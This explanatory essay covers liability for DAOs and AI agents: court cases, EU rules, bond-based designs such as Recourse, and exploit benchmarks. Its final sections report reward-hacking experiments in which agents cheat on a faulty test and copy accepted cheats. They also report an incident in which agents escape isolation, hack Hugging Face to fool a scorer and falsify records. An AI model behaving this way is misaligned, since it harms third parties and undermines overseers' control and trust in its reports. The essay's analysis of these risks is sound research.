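The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) did not accept that the change mattered. In September 2022 it settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading business.

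The CFTC first had to find a way to deliver the lawsuit. It posted the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and announced them on the DAO's discussion forum. Several cryptocurrency groups objected that a technology could not be a defendant and that a help chat was not a valid way to notify one. Judge William Orrick ruled that the DAO could be an unincorporated association under California law, which broadly means people acting together for a common purpose. He accepted the online notice because the DAO had chosen to have no address, but he also told the CFTC to serve the founders, who held tokens.

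Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the DAO to stop trading and take down its website, though closing a website doesn't remove smart contracts from a blockchain. The case shows that a court can identify a defendant even when a system is run by votes, but a default judgment is weak authority on disputed questions because nobody contested the CFTC's arguments.

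Orrick did not decide whether each token holder must pay. The CFTC had defined the association as the people who voted, and one of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this would discourage participation. Someone who voted once on a harmless proposal might be liable, while a larger holder who never voted would not. In another lawsuit, by users who lost money in a hack, a California federal judge ruled in 2023 that holders of the DAO's tokens could plausibly be partners. Partners are personally responsible for a business's debts, so a member with $100 of tokens could in principle face a claim for millions.

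This gives people a reason to put a company between themselves and the software. That may be better for victims, provided the company has enough money or insurance to pay them. It also simplifies lawsuits. The traders suing Polymarket, for example, could name the company instead of the anonymous voters.

### Who answers for an agent?

An AI agent usually has more identifiable people behind it than a DAO does. Suppose a tenant tells a payment agent to send $50,000 to a landlord, and the agent sends the money to a stranger. Any of four parties may have caused the loss. The user (the tenant) may have given unclear instructions, the operator (a payments company) may have skipped a confirmation step, the developer may have trained an unreliable AI model, or the data provider may have supplied the wrong account details for the landlord.

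In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), the legal scholar Lauren Henry Scholz proposes treating some algorithms as "constructive agents", even though they lack legal personality. When a company uses software to negotiate or choose the terms of a deal, she argues, the result should bind the company much as a human representative's agreement would. The company could not escape a contract by saying it did not know what terms its program would choose.

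A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$800.

Scholz's proposal mainly settles whether a contract exists, which is not the tenant's problem. It also does not settle what the agent had permission to do. A human representative who exceeds their authority may still bind their employer if the employer made them look authorised. Lobstar Wilde could plausibly have had authority to tip strangers, and a recipient might reasonably have believed in a gift of a few hundred dollars. A person would have to judge whether a recipient could believe that the owner had authorised a gift a thousand times larger.

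**A separate regime for each kind of behaviour.** Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, two legal theorists, argue in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that no single rule suits everything software does. They base the rule on the social role that the software plays:

| Role of the software | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| It makes decisions on someone's behalf | A payment agent sends rent to a stranger | The person or firm it acts for, as an employer pays for an employee's wrongdoing |
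| It works so closely with people that nobody can separate their contributions | An analyst and a model produce a forecast together | The enterprise that combines them |
| It is one of many connected systems, and nobody can trace the harm to a particular one | Thousands of trading agents worsen a crash | A fund that the industry pays into |

The first regime would help the tenant, who would have to show that the agent made a wrongful decision but not that anyone at the payments company was careless. The third covers cases where ordinary lawsuits fail because each contribution to the harm is too small, or too hard to separate from the others, to prove.

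The result depends heavily on who sorts the cases, though, because an operator would much prefer the third category, where other companies share the cost, and would try to portray its own agent's error as a product of the wider system. The theory gives a judge better categories, but a program could not easily apply them, because deciding whether two contributions are separable is a judgment about what happened.

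Another proposal would make oracles liable by default when they supply false information to a smart contract. The argument is that an oracle is often best placed to check the fact, and that a default would at least give everyone a known starting point, which they could change by agreement. In the tenant's case, the data provider would have to pay for the wrong account details unless it had agreed otherwise.

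Liability would raise the price of information. If an oracle gets one report in a thousand wrong, and each report controls a $100,000 payment, its expected liability is $100 per report. A service that now charges $5 would have to raise its fee above $100, limit its liability or stop serving large contracts. The rule also requires a solvent defendant, and UMA's anonymous voters don't provide one.

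The default would not have helped Mango's depositors, because Mango's oracle accurately reported what people were paying for MNGO on the exchanges it tracked. Whoever set Mango's lending rules made the mistake of allowing loans against a price that one trader could raise by himself.

### The EU's rules on defective software

The European Union has already chosen a default defendant for some of these harms. Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software counted as a product.

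The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether it is installed on a device or runs in the cloud. The manufacturer is strictly liable, so a victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may consider a product's ability to learn after its release, and a developer that controls updates can remain liable for defects that appear later.

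Victims of an AI system often cannot show what went wrong inside it. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, the directive lets courts order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. A court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Both rules change who has to explain an uncertain event. An encoded rule that applies only after a breach is verified cannot easily do this.

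The directive may also cover data providers. It treats a digital service as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without the service, and its recitals mention a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. By analogy, a price feed built into a trading product might count. But the recitals also exclude information as such, so courts will have to decide when a data feed becomes part of the product.

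None of this helps the tenant recover $50,000. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. It does not cover pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any such damage. Only natural persons can claim. The directive therefore covers an agent that deletes someone's family photographs or causes a fire in their kitchen, but probably not one that makes a bad trade.

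Bonds on a blockchain have roughly the opposite strengths. A program can measure an unauthorised transfer to the cent, but it cannot directly detect whether a kitchen has burned down or assess how much compensation the owner should receive for injuries. The two approaches therefore compete less than their supporters might expect.

In most countries, manufacturers can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence. Developers of AI models will probably invoke it often, because learned behaviour is hard to predict. Courts will then have to decide whether it is enough to show that nobody had tested for the defect. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for that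 product.

For losses outside the directive, victims in the EU must rely on contract law and national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What a judge can consider, and when

Under the directive, a judge must still decide what safety a person was entitled to expect, and other parts of the law give judges similar discretion. If an operator forfeits its bond because a customer telephoned to request a forbidden transfer, the operator can offer that request as an excuse in court, but the program in the earlier example cannot take it into account.

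Courts also consider proportion. In *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a contractual penalty is unenforceable if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. A contract that took an operator's whole $50,000 bond over a $10 breach might well fail that test. With an ordinary contract, the operator could refuse to pay and wait for the other side to sue. The same legal rule applies to a smart contract, but the code takes the money first, so the operator has to find the recipient, sue, and go without the money until the court decides.

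Judges can also protect people who never used the software. Mango's token holders agreed not to pursue Eisenberg, but they could not waive the interests of traders on other exchanges or of the public. An encoded agreement binds the people whose assets it holds, and it protects outsiders only if its designers provided for them.

Court rulings can take years. The Peraire-Buenos' scheme lasted about 12 seconds, and the judgment came more than three and a half years later. *Quoine* took almost three years from the trades to the final appeal, and Eisenberg's case has lasted more than four years without a final decision. The Ooki judgment took only about nine months, mainly because nobody appeared to defend the case. By contrast, the first large freeze in the Binance theft came within an hour.

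Enforcing judgments across borders adds further delay. Tokens can pass through ten countries in a minute, but a judgment from one country may need a court's approval in another before it can be enforced there. If the thief works for the North Korean government, a court order is of little use except against exchanges and issuers that handle the money.

English courts allow claims against unidentified defendants, or "persons unknown". In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2022), a judge let a fraud victim, Fabrizio D'Aloia, serve papers by sending a token to the wallets involved. D'Aloia later pursued a claim against an exchange that he said had received part of his money. He lost at trial in 2024 because his evidence did not adequately trace the stolen coins to the account at the exchange. The ledger recorded every transfer, but the thieves had mixed his coins with other people's, so the court still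 had to decide which money was his.

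## Encoded liability designed for AI agents, and a test of it

A victim in D'Aloia's position has to find a defendant, prove where the money went and wait for a judgment. Several designs published in 2026 would have operators of AI agents lock up money in advance, which could spare their customers some of this. Each design also has people make some of the decisions. One design, Recourse, comes with a test of how much harm it would leave uncompensated.

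### A stake, a deadline and a panel

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe how an AI agent might hand parts of a job to other agents or to people. The three work at Google DeepMind. Their procedure for disputes resembles UMA's:

1. The agent that takes on a task posts a stake in a smart contract, which also holds the payment.
2. When the agent submits its work, the contract treats the task as successful unless the client objects within a set period and posts a matching bond.
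3. If software cannot resolve the objection, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it.
4. The contract releases the stake or slashes it, depending on the ruling.

To keep disputes rare, the client should delegate only tasks whose results someone can check precisely, and should split any task that is too vague until each piece has its own test. This will probably help with code and calculations, but pieces that pass their own tests may still not work together. For example, an agent planning a business trip could confirm that one helper had booked a flight under $600 and another had booked a hotel near the office, but miss that the hotel was booked for the following week. Daian suspected a similar blind spot in the reviewers of The DAO.

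Step 3 again requires human judgment, unless the panel consists of AI agents. AI panels would be faster and cheaper, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could hide instructions in its work to mislead an AI reviewer. They also warn that agents built on the same few models may fail together. The models that Kota tested on Kalshi questions tended to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them could easily reach a unanimous but wrong decision.

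A client who discovers a serious error after the dispute period ends gets nothing from the stake, though the agent's reputation still suffers. Ordinary contract law, by contrast, usually gives people years to sue.

Liability also has to pass through subcontractors. Suppose a customer hires a booking agent, which hires a payment agent that loses $50,000. Under the proposal, the customer claims from the booking agent's side, which then claims from the payment agent's side. If the payment agent staked $5,000 and its operator has nothing else, the booking agent's operator has to absorb the remaining $45,000 or leave the customer short.

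Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. These are points where an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. Accepting liability helps only if someone has the money to pay. Asking a human allows for human judgment before any harm occurs, but people who receive too many requests will start approving them without reading them.

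*PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft specification by an independent author, makes liability a required part of the contract that both agents sign and passes it down to subcontractors. Sharma objects that existing specifications let agents identify themselves, delegate authority, keep records and move money, but make nobody financially responsible when a result is never delivered.

### Taking the stake from a human owner

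In the economy of agents that Ruan proposes, every agent must have a human owner. If the agent breaks the terms of a job, the system can take the owner's stake, lower their reputation or ban them from deploying agents. This is close to what Xu calls sponsor liability, with a stake to secure it. A human committee writes a charter that overrides anything the agents agree among themselves.

Ruan illustrates the design with an invented bank whose agents settle cross-border payments. One agent holds back a €340,000 payment to a Brazilian commodity trader because of a news report from 2023. The bank's encoded rule requires a review of any recipient with bad press in the previous 36 months. The trader's lawyers object that their client has since fixed the problem.

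The dispute goes to three people: a compliance officer from the bank, a neutral examiner and a specialist authorised by a financial regulator. They find that the agent applied the rule correctly but that the rule is too strict. They unanimously approve the payment and recommend an exception for problems that a company has fixed. The rule's drafters had not considered such a case, much as the council in H. L. A. Hart's example had not considered a toy car. So even in a story written to show the system working, people overrule an encoded rule that was correctly applied.

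In another invented incident, a corrupted data feed reverses the results of 47 sanctions checks. A monitoring contract detects that an agent is clearing 94% of payments in one category, up from its usual 89.2%, and freezes that part of the job within 11 seconds. Software then attributes the error to the data supplier, and the agent's owner keeps the stake. A real supplier might reply that the agent should have questioned such an unusual run of approvals. Choosing between those explanations means deciding how careful an agent ought to be, the kind of question the law decides by a standard of "reasonable care".

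Ruan and Zhang (2026) develop the idea further in *AgentCity*, where agents write the everyday rules as smart contracts and ordinary software carries them out. Humans adjudicate and set the minimum stakes and the thresholds for automatic freezes. Ruan and Zhang write that a compliance check makes unconstitutional rules "impossible, not merely punishable". That can be true only of violations the check can recognise. Beanstalk's attacker, for example, passed every check in its contract.

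### What Recourse will and won't cover

Recourse, released in September 2026, deals with the narrower problem of residual harm, which is the loss that remains after an agent's permitted action goes wrong and software repairs what it can. Recourse tries to settle who gets paid for that loss and how much.

If software can fully reverse an action, there is nothing to pay for. An action is compensable if it may leave a loss that a formula can price, such as missing rows in a database. Recourse excludes data leaks, irreversible transfers and physical harm. It would therefore not cover Lobstar Wilde's giveaway, even though the ledger recorded the exact amount. It also would not cover a tenant's rent if the agent had sent it to a stranger by an irreversible payment.

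Before an agent can take a compensable action under Recourse, its operator registers a contract that fixes five things:

- **Scope:** the type of action and the resource it may touch, such as updates to one database table.
- **Recovery:** the routine that will try to undo a mistake, for example by restoring a backup.
- **Evidence:** the records that a claim needs and how trustworthy they must be.
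- **Payout:** a formula with a cap.
- **Bond:** the money that backs the payouts.

A sample contract for database updates caps each payout at $1,000 and requires a $10,000 bond. Another, for an agent that overwrites the history of a code repository, caps each payout at $500 and requires a $5,000 bond.

After a failure, Recourse checks whether the claim is objectively settleable, meaning that the payout follows from the records without anyone's opinion. The records have to show what the agent changed and what was there before. The recovery routine must have run properly on a recent backup. The payout formula must not depend on a subjective term, and the loss must have stayed within the covered resource and below the cap. A router, the program that directs claims, then chooses one of three destinations:

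| What the router finds | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| Every condition holds | UMA's oracle accepts it unless someone disputes it in time, and the bond pays |
| The evidence is incomplete, the recovery went wrong or the payout calls for an opinion | An arbitrator such as Kleros decides |
| The loss spread to other systems or exceeded the cap | Recourse excludes it |

The designers tested the router on a clean claim and nine kinds of fault. As they intended, it sent the clean claim to automatic payment, seven of the faults to arbitration and two to exclusion. The same team wrote the router, the conditions and the expected answers, so the test shows little more than that the program follows its instructions.

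The preparation for that test is more informative. Two people independently classified the ten cases from the contract text. They disagreed on two, a recovery that partly failed and a loss above the cap, and the designers settled both by consulting the protocol's rules. Customers and operators will probably disagree about some cases too.

Recourse also grades evidence by who can check it. The best grade, L0, is for evidence anyone can verify by replaying it. L1 evidence carries a signature from the service provider, such as the company that hosts a database. L2 evidence comes from an environment that only the operator controls, and a fourth grade covers anything weaker. If a contract requires the provider's signature and it is missing, the claim goes to arbitration.

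### An agent deletes too many rows

Suppose a customer asks an agent to delete 500 expired accounts from a database table. The agent writes the search condition too broadly and deletes 5,000. The table is within the agent's scope, so no permission check stops the deletion. The recovery routine restores a backup from half an hour earlier, which is recent enough under the contract. The table is offline for 40 minutes, and 200 rows added since the backup are lost.

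The contract in this example uses the sample's $1,000 cap and $10,000 bond. Its invented formula pays $2 for each missing row and $5 for each minute offline, so the payout is $400 + $200 = $600. The agent's software signs a receipt with these numbers and the hosting company countersigns it. If nobody disputes the claim, the customer receives $600 from the bond.

In the designers' notation, A is the loss that remains after recovery, P is the payout under the formula and B is the bond. Then

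uncompensated harm = A − min(A, P, B)

If the customer lost $900 in orders and staff time, $300 remains uncompensated. The formula counts rows but doesn't account for their value. If all 200 had been test entries, the receipt would still support a $600 payout.

Small changes in the facts would change how the claim is handled. If the restore had stopped halfway, an arbitrator would have to review the claim. If a warehouse program had read the damaged table and cancelled a day's shipments before the restore, Recourse would exclude the claim, and the customer would have to negotiate or sue.

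The receipt also cannot show that the deletion was a mistake unless the contract recorded how many rows the customer wanted deleted. If the customer had phoned the operator and asked for all 5,000 to be removed, the operator would have to dispute the claim, and somebody would have to decide whom to believe. A signature can prove that the agent deleted 5,000 rows, but not that the customer asked for this. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, rejects the assumption that a valid cryptographic proof means a party has satisfied the contract.

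### What the simulation measured

The designers compared Recourse with several alternatives on the same simulated database failures. Across 50 runs from ten random starting points, Recourse left on average 49.8% less uncompensated harm than a system that only tried to repair the damage locally, with a margin of error of 12.6 percentage points either way. That margin was calculated as if the runs were independent, but each starting point supplied five of them, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

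An ordinary escrow with the same payout rule, run by one company without a blockchain, did exactly as well. This was almost inevitable, because the designers gave both systems the same failures, formula and cap.

A separate set of runs shows where the improvement came from. They used an approval rate of 0.6, which apparently means that a simulated human approver would allow 60% of risky actions. One unit of harm equals one deleted row.

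| System | Harm done | Restored | Paid out | Left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Permission check only | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Local recovery | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Ordinary escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Compared with local recovery, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by 2,530 units. Payouts account for 1,198 of these units, and the other 1,332, slightly more than half, come from harmful actions that Recourse blocked before they ran. In Grant and Keohane's terms, this second part came from a check rather than accountability. A gate that refused the same actions would have prevented the same harm without a bond, although an operator with a bond at risk has a better reason to install such a gate.

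The payouts moved losses from the customer to the operator without reducing the total harm, and they covered only about a third of what remained after recovery. The table also omits what was lost by refusing actions, some of which may have been useful.

Human approval did better than local recovery even though it repaired nothing, but the designers did not test the two together. If recovery had restored the same 1,796 units when combined with approval, only 2,171 would have remained, fewer than with Recourse. It might well have restored fewer, since some of the repairable actions would not have run. Someone choosing between these systems would want to see the combination tested, including the cost of the approvers' time.

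The simulation tests only compensation. It cannot show whether a bond makes operators more careful, because its failures came from a script and would have occurred at the same rate with a bond of any size. Testing deterrence would require observing operators who stand to lose real money.

### When nobody checks, or everything fails at once

The designers also tried to break the system. Uncompensated loss rose from 3,782 units in the undisturbed version to 18,853, about five times as much, when claims were inflated and nobody challenged them. This was the worst result of any attack they tried. It is also quite plausible that inflated claims would go unchallenged, because checking a $600 claim could cost more than the reward for exposing it, and a stranger would need access to a private database to check it.

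Challengers can also do damage. In one test, a group of them colluded to reject valid claims and succeeded 58% of the time. In another, customers exaggerated their losses and the dispute process rejected every claim. Loss still rose to 5,272 units, apparently because the genuine part of each claim also went unpaid. Nexus Mutual's assessors handled a similar problem better by rejecting Sherlock's first claim and then approving a smaller one.

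The designers argue that a flash loan attack like the one on Beanstalk would not work against their design, because disputes depend on a fixed bond for each claim rather than on votes that someone can borrow. They did not test attacks on the jurors who would hear arbitrated cases.

In the simulation, the bond ran short when too many failures happened at once. A bond ten times the payout cap can pay ten claims in full, so it covered bursts of eight failures but fell 2,983 units short at 16. One faulty update could easily cause 16 agents to make the same mistake in an afternoon.

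A larger bond would cover more claims at once but would sit idle most of the time. When failures came separately, a bond equal to the cap worked as well as any larger one, because no single payout could exceed the cap. At the largest size tested, only 3% of the bond was in use. If the operator could earn 5% elsewhere, tying up $10,000 would cost it $500 a year to guarantee payouts of at most $1,000 each.

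### What a claim would cost

The designers estimate that settling an undisputed claim on Base, a network built on Ethereum, would cost $278 in fees, or 28% of the $1,000 cap. A disputed claim would cost $309. These figures are illustrations that assume fees about 4,500 times as high as those the designers measured on Base's test network, where an undisputed claim would cost around six cents. The same assumptions make Base more expensive than Ethereum itself, where the cost would be $167, although people mostly use networks like Base because they are cheaper.

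The $278 also includes $87 for registering the contract, which an operator does only once, so later claims would cost at most about $191. But none of these figures includes the arbitrator's fee, the bonds that UMA requires or the return the operator gives up on its own bond. A customer who lost $30 could afford to claim at test-network fees but not at any of the dollar figures above.

### Evidence from the party that would pay

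Recourse has run only on a test network, with tokens that have no value. The designers connected it to UMA's oracle there, but Kleros does not operate on that network, so they wrote a stand-in arbitrator. As a result, no real person has taken part in arbitration, which handles most of the difficult cases (seven of the nine faults in the routing test lead to it). The contracts seem sound. In 384,000 randomly generated calls, the designers found no sequence that made a contract pay more than its cap.

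Recourse's designers also ran 60 trial actions on a real database program, a code repository and a simulated cloud service, all on a local machine. Recourse refused 19 of them as out of scope. For the database actions it admitted, recovery reduced the harm from 33 units to 17. The software produced a signed receipt every time, but the designers rate these receipts as L2 because only the operator could inspect the database once the trial ended. A second program confirming the result on the same machine would not count as an independent check.

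Reaching L1 would require the hosting company to sign a record that the operator could not forge. The software that connects Recourse to databases and cloud services cannot yet obtain such records. Until it can, automatic payment depends on trusting the operator, whose software classifies the failure, runs the repair and stores the evidence. The operator would lose money if that evidence showed a large loss. Ethereum's validators do not have this control over the evidence against them, since anyone can read two contradictory signatures.

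### What the blockchain adds

If an ordinary escrow compensates customers equally well, using a blockchain needs another justification. Recourse's designers claim four advantages: neutral custody of the bond, payment without the operator's cooperation, a public right to challenge, and a claims history that an operator's other customers can read.

Custody and payment are the strongest of these. An operator that controls the money can delay, demand more documents or go bankrupt, while a smart contract pays once the oracle or the arbitrator has answered. This would matter most to a customer in another country who could not afford to sue. But the custody is not entirely neutral, because Recourse holds its bonds in USDC, which Circle can freeze, as it did after the Binance theft. An escrow company can also pay without the operator's consent if their agreement allows it, and banks have long sold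 standby letters of credit, under which the bank pays when the customer presents the right documents.

The right to challenge is less useful for a private database than for a Polymarket bet. Thousands of people can look at a photograph of Zelenskyy's jacket, but only the operator, the customer and perhaps the hosting company can tell whether 200 rows are missing. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge a similar limit in their own system, where the ledger records which services handled a task but not what happened inside them. A public claims history could help insurers set prices, provided that operators cannot start again under a new name.

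None of this improves the decision in a disputed case. An arbitrator misled by a receipt will make the same mistake whether a bank or a smart contract holds the money. *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (Arnone and Giacalone, 2026) proposes a system that leaves decisions requiring interpretation to human mediators or lawyers. Smart contracts register disputes, timestamp records, hold funds and carry out agreed results, while AI helps people describe their claims and organise the evidence.

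Arnone and Giacalone designed their system for people who struggle with digital wallets, private keys and transaction records. They would also struggle to make a claim under Recourse, even with a strong case.

Two companies under the same legal system could probably get nearly all of Recourse's benefits from an escrow agreement. Recourse is more useful to a customer who hires a stranger's agent abroad, but that customer is also the least able to question the operator's records. In both cases, a receipt signed by the database host would probably help more than any further improvement to the contract that holds the bond.

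## Where AI agents strain the blockchain precedents

Recourse against an AI agent depends on records that its operator keeps, whereas offences by Ethereum's validators are public. AI agents also differ from the traders and validators in the blockchain disputes in how cheaply they find flaws, how often they fail together, whom they can hurt, how easily they change names and whether anybody controls them. Some of these differences make encoded rules less effective, and others make people less able to step in when the rules fail.

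### Loopholes at about a dollar a contract

Finding a flaw in a smart contract used to take rare skill. Anthropic's SCONE-bench tests how well AI models can find a flaw in a real contract and use it to take the money in a simulation. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used 12 contracts whose exploits became public only after the models' training data ended. With eight attempts at each contract, Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next best model.

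They also found that the amount Anthropic's recent models took had doubled every 0.7 months. That rate cannot last, because a total starting at $35 million would pass $100 billion, roughly what open-source smart contracts hold, in about eight months. A few rich contracts also have a large effect on the total, so the number of contracts exploited is probably a steadier measure. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the test can show little of their improvement because one model had already exploited every contract in it.

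Every contract in that test had a known flaw, so the result doesn't show what it costs to search through contracts that may be sound. The Decoder reported on an earlier experiment that came closer, in which AI agents reviewed 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. For GPT-5, the search cost about $3,476, or $1.22 a contract, and the simulated takings were $3,694. At those prices, a thief would have made a profit of only about $218.

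Fast automated searches for contract flaws are a particular problem for the small bonds that designers propose for AI agents. Few skilled attackers would spend a week studying a contract that holds $5,000, the size of one of Recourse's sample bonds, but a program could check thousands of such contracts in a day. Operators would probably also copy the same contract, so one flaw could expose all their bonds.

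Defenders can use the same tools before anyone deposits money. If thousands of operators use one template, they can easily afford to check it thoroughly. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built a test called EVMbench partly to encourage defensive use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting known flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier.

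The models did worse at defence. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* lists the best scores at launch, which were 45.6% for finding flaws and 41.5% for fixing them. If a contract has three flaws and a reviewer has an independent 45.6% chance of spotting each, the reviewer finds all three less than 10% of the time, while an attacker needs only one.

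Those scores date from February 2026, and newer models probably do better at both attack and defence. OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells security audits, also found that the test wrongly labelled at least four flaws "high severity" when nobody could exploit them in practice. The instructions may also explain part of the gap. OpenAI observed that agents told to drain a contract keep trying until the money is gone, whereas agents asked to audit one sometimes stop after finding a single problem. A developer could therefore have agents simulate thefts from its own contract, fix each flaw they exploit and repeat until the thefts fail.

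That would still miss some failures. EVMbench replays transactions one after another and leaves out anything that depends on precise timing, so it would probably miss a failure like MakerDAO's, where zero bids won because congestion had delayed everyone else's. Developers also check a contract with the models available when they release it, while attackers can try again with every later model. To keep up, somebody must be able to pause or replace the contract, which gives them the power to override its rules.

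### One fault in many agents

Ethereum raises its penalty when many validators fail together, but it never has to use that money to compensate victims. A liability scheme for AI agents has to pay victims, so it can run out of money if many agents make the same mistake at the same time.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether they learn to cheat from each other. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but they could report the fault.

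When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a record of each other's work. Among those that saw that the tests had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The cheats in these teams arose on their own, so some teams may have had more tempting problems. But the effect also appeared when Vaid controlled the record's contents. Alone or with an empty record, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, but 86% did when the record contained a single accepted cheat. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

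Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. Perhaps the rejected code still showed them a method that worked. No agent in these experiments had a bond to lose, so the results do not show what effect a penalty would have had. But they suggest that publishing every agent's offences, as Recourse's public claims history might, could teach other agents to commit them.

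The shared reserve described earlier shows how this could affect compensation. It held $1 million for 200 agents, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $50,000 loss. If the agents fail independently, the chance of more than 20 losses in a year, enough to exhaust the reserve, is below one in a trillion. Now suppose the only losses come from a fault that spreads to 60 of the agents once in 30 years. Average losses are still $100,000 a year, but the fault costs $3 million when it occurs, and the reserve can pay only a third of that. Recourse's bond ran short for the same reason when 16 simulated failures happened together.

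When nobody posted a warning in Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 30% of the agents had cheated by the last round. Sixty agents is the same share of the total. That figure is only an illustration, since none of 3,055 agents in those networks cheated on a second problem. How far a fault spreads seems to depend heavily on the task.

An insurer could survive a bad year better than a small pool because it also covers houses and ships, which don't fail when an AI model does. It could charge more for agents that use a popular model, or limit how many of them it covers. But spreading the risk over several models may help less than it seems. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that different models tend to fail in similar ways, and a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. An insurer could also exclude widespread faults from its policies,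 as many do with war, but that would remove the cover just when most customers needed it.

Prevention might be a better use of the money. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after a second. Insurers could require operators to tell each other about faults quickly. In another experiment, though, 82% of agents ignored a warning when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. This is an argument against using optimistic oracles for agents' work, since they accept any claim that nobody disputes.

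### A victim who signed nothing

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. The attackers seem to have acted mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check.

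Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

It is hard to think of an encoded rule that would have compensated Hugging Face. Recourse pays only for harm to a resource that its contract names in advance, and it excludes data leaks. A rule that kept the agents off the internet would have prevented the harm, but OpenAI already had controls for that purpose and the agents got around them.

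OpenAI could have posted a bond to compensate anyone whose systems its agents entered without permission. Before paying out, the program holding the bond would need data on whose agents they were, whether the systems' owner had let them in and how much damage they did, and no ledger records any of this. The damage would be especially hard to price. According to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of the agents' actions, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July. A fixed payment per dataset would avoid the argument about price, but it would be the same for a worthless dataset as for one containing thousands of medical records.

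Compulsory car insurance can protect strangers, since a pedestrian can claim against a driver's policy without having signed anything. But number plates identify the cars, and adjusters and courts work out what happened in a collision. A similar scheme for AI agents could ensure money was available, but people would still have to establish the facts.

That can be expensive. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. They had detailed records of about 1,300 agent runs, far more than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

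METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it examined. The changes were small, but they matter for any scheme that pays according to an agent's logs. Recourse's grades of evidence address the risk of an operator altering a record, but here the agents altered the records themselves, without OpenAI's approval. Records held by an outside party, such as a hosting company, would protect against both kinds of tampering.

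An AI safety group sued OpenAI at the end of September, ABC News reported in *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, the group claims that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", and OpenAI calls the claim meritless. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive was not planning to sue. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes his request for computing power as an alternative to a lawsuit.

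On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities. He alleges that they misled the public about safety, monitored their experiments poorly and created a public nuisance. He wants a court to make OpenAI give up any resulting profits and to order changes. OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

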